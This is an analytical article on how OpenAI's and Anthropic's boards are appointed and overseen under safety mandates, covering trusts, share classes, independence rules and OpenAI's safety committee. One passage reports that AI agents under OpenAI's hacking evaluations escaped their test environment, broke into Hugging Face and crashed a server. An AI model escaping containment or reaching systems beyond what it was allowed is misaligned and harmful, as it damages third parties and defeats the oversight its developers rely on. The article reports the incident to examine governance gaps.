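# Boards of AI developers with safety mandates: appointing, removing and replacing directors, and who is represented

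## What a board does and what a safety mandate requires of it

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a corporation. In most companies, the stockholders elect the directors, who appoint a chief executive and other officers to run the business from day to day. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have instead given a separate body the right to choose most or all of their directors. Both have also written a public mission into their charters (the founding document that a corporation files with its state). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, chooses directors at OpenAI. At Anthropic, this right belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

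OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation controls, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic was a business from the start. Its founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that few outside laws or norms yet constrained the companies building it, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, a law professor and two attorneys who helped to design the trust. The founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let it earn profits for investors.

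### Directors, officers, stockholders and trustees

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a corporation's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors usually meet a few times a year, decide by majority vote and leave operations to the officers. A single director has a vote and a right to see the company's records, but cannot give orders to its engineers.

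The board can make some large decisions alone. It can dismiss the chief executive without asking the stockholders, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 with Sam Altman, who was back in the post within five days. It can also issue new shares, up to the number the charter authorises, which raises money and shrinks existing stockholders' stakes. But a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a change to the charter generally requires a board decision followed by a stockholder vote, so directors can block a sale but cannot complete one by themselves.

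A charter or a contract can require further approvals. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the OpenAI Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group sells material assets, rewrites its mission or, with narrow exceptions, creates new shares that can vote for directors. The state based its decision not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on this agreement.

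Corporate law treats the release of an AI model like any other business decision. The board controls it but normally delegates it to officers. A safety mandate for directors therefore affects a decision only if it reaches the board, or if officers hold back because they expect the board to object.

Trustees are one step further from operations than directors. The trustees of Anthropic's trust hold a special share that lets them elect directors, and they exercise their formal power over the company through that vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that nothing in the prospectus allows the trust to dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so. OpenAI's Foundation is in a similar position toward OpenAI Group, with the large difference that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board.

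### To whom directors owe their duties

Directors are fiduciaries, which means the law obliges them to use their power for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to become properly informed before deciding, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put private interests ahead of the interests they serve. Whose interests those are depends on the organisation's legal form.

In an ordinary business corporation, directors serve the company and its stockholders. Courts give them wide latitude, and a board may spend heavily on safety if it believes that accidents would hurt the business. But it may not openly set stockholder value aside. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a defensive measure that the directors of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had justified as a way to preserve a culture of public service. The court reasoned that because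 the directors had chosen a for-profit form, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money and hold shares, but it must use any surplus for its purpose. State attorneys general supervise nonprofits, since there are no stockholders to do it. OpenAI's Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, and under the memorandum with California its directors owe their duties to the Foundation, to its mission and to the public as beneficiary.

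The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It is a for-profit company with stockholders, and its charter names a public benefit that the directors must consider alongside profit. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law permits. Most trusts hold property for named people, but a purpose trust holds property to achieve an aim and has no particular beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues explain that the purpose of Anthropic's trust is broader than safety and mirrors the company's own, so trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to ignore its investors altogether would depart from the trust's purpose as its designers describe it.

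### The duty to balance

Section 362 of the Delaware General Corporation Law defines a PBC as a company whose managers balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Section 365 places that duty on the directors. The statute does not rank or weight the three considerations, so it does not require directors to put safety before profit, although that is a common description of what these structures are for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it registered its shares for public sale, lists the same three considerations and does not rank them either.

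Section 365 also protects directors who have struck a balance. A decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no disqualifying personal interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock is alone enough to disqualify a director only if it would be in an ordinary corporation. Directors do not owe a duty to members of the public merely because the charter names a public benefit, and only stockholders can sue over the balance.

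The PBC form mostly widens what directors may do. A PBC board may give up revenue to protect outsiders without having to argue that the company will profit in the end. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if that reduces near-term stockholder value. But the board may also give heavy weight to revenue. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, raised this objection to OpenAI's restructuring plan of May 2025. It argued that directors of an ordinary PBC would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company changed the default in its charter.

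### OpenAI's mission-only clause

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a limit on what OpenAI Group's board may consider when it decides safety and security issues. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum describes a charter provision under which the board must consider only the mission on these issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware made the same commitment a condition of its consent, according to a statement from the state's attorney general in Delaware News (2025). Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows such a provision because it lets a charter modify how a board exercises its powers. The provision covers the board's own decisions on these issues and everything done by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

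On paper, this is a much stronger rule than balancing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it "a critical foundational requirement", although the campaign considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The campaign regretted that the rule does not expressly cover other decisions in which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The ordinary duty to balance applies to those decisions.

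Outsiders cannot see where OpenAI draws the boundary between the two regimes. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Halting a model because it can help to build weapons is plainly a safety and security decision, while setting the price of a subscription presumably is not. A decision to cut the computing power available for safety research, or to retire a monitoring tool that slows the product down, could fall on either side, and the directors make the initial classification.

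A separate difficulty is that OpenAI's mission does not contain the word "safety". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, concludes in Fortune (2026) that this wording will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017 described a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The present mission has no such phrase, so only the charter clause now excludes profit as a consideration, and only for the decisions it covers.

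Directors can also be distant from the decisions staff make. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Not For Private Gain campaign recounts that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it was not required. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The campaign rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause based on this and other incidents. The evidence supports little more than that, because the clause binds the board and the committee, employees made the known decisions, and neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has disclosed what the directors knew at the time.

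### One release under each rule

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A developer has finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Releasing it now would earn $600 million more than releasing it in three months. Staff estimate a 2 per cent chance that criminals will use it for a major attack, and think three months of work on safeguards would cut that to 0.5 per cent. An attack would do $20 billion of damage, a tenth of which would fall on the company through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by $300 million (1.5 per cent of $20 billion), of which $30 million would fall on the company and $270 million on other people.

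An ordinary board would compare $600 million with $30 million and would probably release.

A PBC board must consider all of this, including the $270 million and the effect on the stated public benefit, which has no dollar figure. It may vote for release because waiting would cost stockholders a net $570 million, more than the total expected harm. It may also vote to wait because the harm would fall on people who never agreed to bear it. Section 365 protects either vote if the directors studied the estimates and had no disqualifying interest. If the attack would do ten times the damage, waiting would avoid an expected loss of $3 billion, and the case for delay would be far stronger. The statute still would not require delay unless nobody of sound judgment would choose release.

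Under OpenAI's clause, the directors must disregard both the $600 million and the company's own $30 million, and decide only whether humanity does better with the model now or in three months. If waiting is better, they must wait, whatever the cost to stockholders. Releasing it now could still be better if, for example, defenders used the model to repair hospital and power-grid software during those three months and that benefit exceeded the added risk of an attack.

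A director might also value revenue as a means to the mission, arguing that it pays for safety research or keeps the company ahead of less careful rivals. This argument has some support in the OpenAI Charter, the principles the company undertook to follow in pursuing its mission, which lists technical leadership as well as long-term safety. Although paragraph 8 rules out the interests of stockholders, its wording does not clearly rule out revenue that a director values for the mission's sake. The Foundation is itself a large stockholder. When the restructuring closed, it held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would incline the Foundation toward speed where caution might be better for the public.

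The clause probably affects decisions by changing the reasons directors can put on record. They can delay a model without giving a commercial reason, and they must be able to defend a release without mentioning returns to investors. This is useful, but it does not require them to choose the safer option.

### The two structures in late 2026

Few AI developers have charters like these. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Alphabet and Meta are ordinary for-profit corporations in which no outside body elects directors to protect a mission. Elon Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that it had given up that status by May 2024. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. A company can drop benefit corporation status by amending its charter, so the commitment lasts only as long as whoever controls amendments wants to keep it.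 OpenAI can't change its mission without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

Anthropic is now a listed company. It announced the closing of its initial public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its board has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four directors and the general stockholder vote elects three, with the co-founders holding 50.1 per cent of that vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong based on the charter in force before the offering, also counts seven seats, four of them elected by the trust.

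OpenAI named eight Foundation directors in mid-2026, seven of whom also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, according to the Italian news report *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors and OpenAI Group has nine.

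| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group PBC) under the control of a nonprofit corporation | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq; a purpose trust holds the right to elect most directors |
| Stated mission | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity |
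| Appointing body | OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | Long-Term Benefit Trust, for four seats; the general stockholder vote fills the other three |
| Number of seats | Nine directors at OpenAI Group by the count above; eleven at the Foundation | Seven |

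## Who has the right to appoint directors

Stockholders of an ordinary company elect all its directors together, usually with one vote per share. Section 141(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a charter give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic each created such a class and issued its shares to the body that appoints directors. The two companies differ in how many seats the class fills and whether anyone else has to agree to the appointments.

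### OpenAI: the Foundation fills every seat

The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N stock, which under the California memorandum carries the sole power to appoint the Group's directors. The Foundation's board chooses a candidate, and the Foundation uses its Class N rights to appoint them. The other stockholders, who held 74 per cent of the Group at the restructuring, have no vote on directors.

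If the Foundation has eleven directors and decides by simple majority, the votes of six are enough to fill any seat. Because the two boards overlap heavily, the directors are largely appointing themselves.

A company could get around an appointment right like this without changing it, by issuing new shares that also vote for directors or by selling its models and computing equipment to another company with a different board. The memorandum blocks both by requiring the Foundation's written approval for the Group to sell material assets, change its mission or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation can therefore veto these transactions when the Group's board proposes them, but its influence over what the board proposes comes from choosing the directors.

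The veto over new voting shares would matter most if OpenAI went public, since buyers of listed shares usually expect to vote for directors. OpenAI had not listed its shares by late November 2026, and no public prospectus with different terms has come to light, so the October 2025 terms are the best available guide to who appoints its board.

### Anthropic's phase-in, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic gave its trust the right to elect directors in stages. Under the plan Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trust's Class T shares would let it elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. The later steps depended on the passage of time or on milestones. Anthropic's charter set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

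Anthropic probably passed the $6 billion mark early. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in 2024 that the company had raised $7 billion in the previous year. But the eight months began only when the board determined that the company had passed the mark, which gave the sitting directors some influence over when their majority would end.

Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the company announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The board had seven seats by then, and going by the list that loops compiled in October, Narasimhan was the fourth director chosen by the trust. The majority lasted until one of the four resigned in May. It is unclear whether the majority came so late because the board was slow to make its determination or because the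 trustees were slow to fill seats they already controlled.

Ordinary stockholders and investors elected the other three directors. Holders of common stock chose Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the shares that venture investors typically receive, had the right to fill one seat and chose Yasmin Razavi.

### The seats after the offering

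The arrangement in Anthropic's prospectus for appointing directors has replaced the earlier one, now that the company's public offering has closed. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

According to the opening pages of Anthropic's registration statement, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who together make up a majority of the authorised members of the board. "Authorised" means that the majority is counted in seats, whether or not they are filled. This protects the trust if Anthropic enlarges the board, because adding only stockholder seats would eventually break the rule that Class T seats form a majority. The rule doesn't protect the trust against vacancies, since an empty Class T seat still counts toward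 the majority even though no one votes from it.

"Generally" appears to allow for an important exception. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story published shortly before the offering, reports that the trust directly fills three of the seven seats and other stockholders fill three. The trust nominates the seventh director but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The story adds that the founders are expected to control this committee.

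The Tech Portal counts four of the seven seats as the trust's without mentioning a condition, and Zinner's reading of the final prospectus also gives the trust four. Both counts are compatible with the consent rule if the seventh seat is legally a Class T seat that the trust can fill only with the committee's agreement. The consent rule is based on the Associated Press's reading of the filing, and the counts that follow assume that this reading is correct and that later amendments kept the rule.

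If it is right, the trust has less unconditional power than under the 2023 plan, which would have let it fill three of five board seats, a majority. It can still fill three seats alone, but the board now has seven.

Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to leave the nomination of directors to independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust's right to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's fourth director.

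### Who has a majority if the committee refuses

If the committee rejects the trust's nominee and the seventh seat stays empty, the board has six directors, three chosen by the trust and three elected in the general stockholder vote. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware statute, a board acts by a majority of the directors present unless its charter or bylaws require more, so a three-to-three vote defeats a proposal.

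A tied board vote favours whoever prefers things as they are. A tie lets a release that officers have already approved go ahead even if the trust's directors want to halt it, but it blocks a large contract that management needs the board to approve.

The quorum rule, which sets the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, adds to the risk of deadlock. By default, Section 141(b) requires a majority of the total number of directors, which is four on a seven-seat board. If one seat is vacant, three of the six directors in office could prevent any decision by staying away.

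A tie-break rule in the older charter would change the result. According to loops, the version in force in September 2026 lets the chief executive break a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, so three votes on his side would be enough. Loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering, so the rule may have been removed.

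| Seventh seat | Trust's directors | Directors from the general vote | Outcome if the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust's nominee, with the committee's consent | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win if the seventh votes with them |
| Empty, no tie-break | 3 | 3 | The proposal fails |
| Empty, chief executive breaks ties | 3 | 3 | The side with the chief executive wins |

The committee may never have to refuse anyone, because trustees who expect a refusal can nominate somebody the founders will accept. That person then holds the deciding vote between two groups of three. Even if the director is excellent and independent, the trust would have had fewer candidates to choose from than its formal majority suggests, and outsiders would see only an ordinary appointment.

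The seventh director's arrival could also change who sits on the nominating committee. Delaware boards normally choose the members of their committees by majority vote. Unless the charter or an agreement fixes the nominating committee's members, four directors acting together could therefore replace them, while three could not. The founders thus have most reason to be careful about consent while the seventh seat is empty.

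### The founders' share and the other three seats

Stockholders elect the remaining three directors by a general vote, which the founders control through a single share. Anthropic issued this Class F share to Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not elect, however many other shares there are. It carries no right to dividends or other money. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold mostly Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one.

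Founders' holdings reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* imply that there are roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares after the offering. Those shares together have 49.9 per cent of the vote. For the Class F share to have the other 50.1 per cent, it must count for

7.5 billion × (50.1 ÷ 49.9) ≈ 7.53 billion votes.

If every Class A holder voted for one candidate and Founder LLC voted for another, the founders' candidate would win by about 30 million votes. Class A holders could not change this result by buying more shares, because a purchase only moves votes from one Class A holder to another. Issuing new shares would not change it either. If Anthropic issued another 1.5 billion Class A shares, Class A holders would have 9 billion votes, and the Class F share's votes would rise to about 9.04 billion.

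The founders' real margin is wider because each also has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through personal Class A shares, or 11.2 per cent for all seven. If they vote together, they control 61.3 per cent. Many small investors never vote, which further raises the founders' share of the votes cast.

Under cumulative voting, a stockholder may add up the votes for all open seats and give them to one candidate. With three seats open, anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of electing one director, so a minority with 38.7 per cent could secure a seat. Delaware allows cumulative voting only if the charter provides for it. Anthropic evidently does not use it, since it tells Class A buyers in its filing that they generally cannot affect a director election "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark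 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how the Class F share votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore control it. Under the terms Lichtenberg describes, if no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Seven founders choosing between two candidates will always produce a majority unless someone abstains, but if one founder left, the remaining six could split three to three. If Class A holders then favoured a rival candidate by 55 to 45, the Class F votes would split the same way and the rival would win. Public holders can therefore decide an election when the founders are deadlocked, so the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) exaggerates slightly in saying that they have zero voice.

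The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general elections, but the board would move to staggered three-year terms, so only part of it would be up for election each year.

The founders' 50.1 per cent and the trust's majority apply to different votes, so they cannot be added together or set against each other. The Class F share has no vote in the election of Class T directors, and the trust's Class T share generally has no vote on anything else. Founder LLC could block a merger at the stockholder vote, and the Class T directors could block it at the board if all four of their seats were filled. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, relaying a CNBC report, notes that Anthropic tells investors the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer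 harder.

### The case for an appointing body with no money at stake

Anthropic bases its argument for the trust on rare and extreme events. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it expects the trustees to focus mainly on long-range issues, for example by making sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else.

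The argument for letting trustees choose directors is that stockholders collect the profit from an early release, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a serious accident. A PBC's directors may take those people into account, but directors who need stockholders' votes to stay in office still have a reason to side with stockholders. Trustees who own no shares can choose directors without considering how the choice will affect the share price. The Class T share suits this purpose because it pays nothing and the trust cannot sell it.

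OpenAI's Foundation, unlike the trust, has a financial interest in the company. Its stock and warrant gain value when the company does, which gives it more to spend on its work. That may encourage patience as well as haste, because a charity with a large holding has much to lose from a disaster.

The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the main evidence about how such independence holds up under pressure. OpenAI's directors at the time had no duty to increase profits for stockholders, but according to TIME, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity campaigned for Altman's return, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The episode supports the fear that investors will push a safety-minded board aside. It also shows that the legal right to appoint directors, or to serve as one, may not be enough when the people who object provide money and labor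 the company cannot operate without. Anthropic's trust faces the same difficulty, which its Class T share does not solve.

Trustees with no money at stake may still choose directors badly. They lose nothing if they pick a poor director, and they depend on others for much of what they know about the company. When the prospectus appeared, Anthropic's four trustees had backgrounds in global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by La Nación, says trustees who disagree with the board's decisions may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

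### The case for founders, and for investors

Anthropic describes its seven co-founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The claim has some merit, because they know the technology far better than most trustees could, and they left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts the plan, which spreads control beyond Anthropic's chief executive, with SpaceX's public offering, which concentrated power in Elon Musk. Control comes from membership of the LLC, so a founder can give away almost all of their fortune and keep a share of control.

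But the founders have a financial interest in the company. At the offering price, each had shares and options worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledge weakens but does not remove their incentive to favour revenue over safety. Some of the founders also run the company, so they help choose directors whose job includes judging their work. A trust that could fill four seats without anyone's consent would be a much stronger check on them than one that needs the nominating committee's agreement for the fourth.

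Defenders of founder control can cite stock returns, but these are weak evidence about a structure whose stated purpose is partly to protect people who own no stock. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on keeping control, so these companies may have done well for the same reasons that their founders could keep control.

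Investors have the simplest claim to choose directors, since they supply the money and lose it if the company fails. Their votes also let them replace managers who perform badly, but no outside group has that power over the trustees or the founders. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other stockholders, and that the voting rights of the trust and the founders do not depend on their economic stake. Buyers of Class A shares bear the financial risk of decisions made by people they cannot vote out.

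Investors do not always push for speed. The Straits Times reports that activist stockholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Large funds that own shares in thousands of companies also have a reason to be cautious, because an AI accident that damaged the wider economy would reduce the value of their other holdings.

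The objection to investor control is therefore mostly that investors can't be relied on to support a safety mandate. Some would support a costly delay, while others would sell their shares or vote for directors who promised to end it, and nobody can know in advance which group would hold a majority when the decision came. Anthropic's founders and trustees are at least identifiable people with a declared commitment to the mission. But limiting investors' say over directors restricts those who want the company to be more careful as much as those who want it to grow faster.

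## Who sits on the board: independence, overlapping seats and safety committees

A company's board usually includes some of its executives, and the other directors come from outside. The outside directors judge the executives' plans and set their pay, which is easier for people who don't depend on those executives for a job. At a developer with a safety mandate, they may also have to delay a profitable model that management wants to release, and the usual rules on independence do little to prepare them for that.

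### What counts as independent, and who decides

OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or a member of management, and can't have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Outsiders can check who works for the company, but the Group's board decides whether any other tie is serious enough to stop a director from counting as independent. If the Group has nine directors, five must be independent. Sam Altman is the only executive among them, so the board could find that three of the other eight aren't independent and still comply.

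Several directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* when they joined. Both businesses are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, adds that the director Adam D'Angelo holds shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California.

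Directors can recuse themselves from a vote on a contract with their own company. Recusal doesn't help much when the vote is about releasing a model. A long delay could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, and so lower the value of shares in a supplier such as Cerebras, but nobody would record the release as a transaction with Cerebras.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement for an independent majority. Noncompliance would be hard to prove because the agreement lets the board judge who is independent. The campaign has a stronger case for asking OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and publish the standard it applies. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the Group had set up the audit, compensation and nominating committees it had promised to fill only with independent directors.

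Stock exchanges add firmer tests. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 also relies on the board's opinion, but it lists ties that rule a director out. Among them are a job at the company in the past three years, more than $120,000 in pay from it (other than director's fees) within twelve months of that period, and an executive post at a business that trades heavily with it. "Heavily" means payments above 5 per cent of the recipient's annual revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the limit is

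5% × $40 billion = $2 billion.

A bank's chief executive could therefore pass this test even if the bank paid the developer $1.9 billion a year for its software. OpenAI isn't listed, so the rule doesn't yet apply to it.

Under Nasdaq's rules too, a director who owns shares can count as independent. This fits the rules' original purpose of protecting stockholders from managers who might overpay themselves or hide bad results, since a director with a large holding has good reason to watch for both. But that director also gains from an early release. Independence from management therefore gives the public little protection when managers and stockholders want the same thing.

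### The controlled-company exemption

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its trust elects a majority of the board. This exempts it from several independence requirements, including the one on director nominations.

| Nasdaq requirement | Ordinary listed company | Controlled company |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Required | Exempt |
| Independent directors choose or recommend nominees | Required | Exempt |
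| Independent compensation committee | Required | Exempt |
| Independent audit committee | Required | Required |
| Regular meetings of independent directors without executives | Required | Required |

The usual argument for the exemption is that an independent nominating committee would offer little protection, because a majority holder, such as a parent company that owns 80 per cent of a subsidiary, can choose the board anyway.

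This argument fits Anthropic poorly. The trust is the controlling holder, but the exemption helps a founder, Daniela Amodei. Her seat on the nominating committee may let her limit the trust's choice of a seventh director.

Anthropic could give up the exemption and fill the committee with outsiders. It would lose little, because the founders could still elect three directors through their Class F share. The company already has a lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. That role matters more at Anthropic than at many companies because Daniela Amodei also chairs the board.

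### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI's directors may have difficulty supervising the company even if they are independent of management, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they supervise, that of OpenAI Group. To replace a Group director by simple majority, the two who serve only on the Foundation's board would have to persuade four of the other nine to vote against someone they serve with on the Group's board.

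A practical advantage of overlap is that directors who attend the Group's meetings know its finances, products and disputes firsthand, while a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on what the Group chose to report. The two roles also conflict less in law on safety and security than on other matters, because the mission-only clause applies to the Group's board as well.

Overlapping seats become a problem when the Foundation and the company want different things. OpenAI Group must provide staff, research access and AI models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the Foundation asked for thirty of the Group's best engineers to check the company's safety work for six months, nine of the eleven directors deciding whether the request was reasonable would also have a duty to the company that would lose the engineers.

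Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would struggle to keep the two sets of duties apart. The campaign added that if those directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the Group's directors would mean almost nothing.

The agreement with California addresses overlapping seats in three ways. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may not serve on the Group's board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director must also not be on the Group's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each organization.

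Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the restructuring took effect and still does. He serves only on the Foundation's board. Finding a second director who sits only on that board took longer. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, which increased the overlap. The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September, seven weeks before the 28 October deadline.

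OpenAI therefore met the deadline on the most natural reading of the agreement, although the wording leaves some doubt. The agreement requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant already serving in October 2025, Christiano's appointment would not count, and one of the existing directors would have had to give up a seat at the Group. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which accuses OpenAI of doing the bare minimum, accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

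The share of Foundation directors who sit outside the Group's board has risen modestly, from one of eight (12.5 per cent) before July to two of eleven (18 per cent) now. As an observer at the Group, Christiano can hear its board's arguments and take part in the Foundation's decisions without owing the Group a director's duty.

Training is the weakest of the remedies. It can teach directors to notice which role they are acting in, but they still hold seats on both boards. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver the training, so an employee of the supervised company helps explain the supervisors' duties to them. If the Foundation board had its own lawyer, directors could ask for advice when a particular vote put those duties in conflict. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the board has one.

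### What OpenAI's safety committee receives and may require

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the Group's board cannot abolish it. Its chair may attend every meeting of the Group's board and committees. He also receives everything the board regularly receives, and any additional information it gets about AI safety and security.

These rights make the chair only as well informed as a Group director, and neither will hear of a warning that stays among engineers. The Foundation can request more information under its right of access to the Group's research and staff, but someone has to know what to request.

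The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even when the model falls below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. Those thresholds cover only the hazards that the company has thought to define, so a committee bound by them could not stop a model that was dangerous in some new way.

The agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a right to halt, because a committee short of time or evidence can block a release by withholding approval, rather than having to object before the model goes out. OpenAI has not published the contract, or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval in advance.

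It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends before release. It oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, which should include testing. But the strongest measure the agreement mentions is halting a release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. The committee could reasonably argue that "mitigation measures" include stopping a test or a training run, but it would be better to state this explicitly, since systems can now cause damage before they are released.

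### The committee's part in the delays of 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, according to the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, its requests for more information before a final review had caused a delay. He also said nobody had pushed back. Without the models' names, the lengths of the delays or the reasons for them, it is impossible to know whether the committee stopped something dangerous or waited a few days for a missing report.

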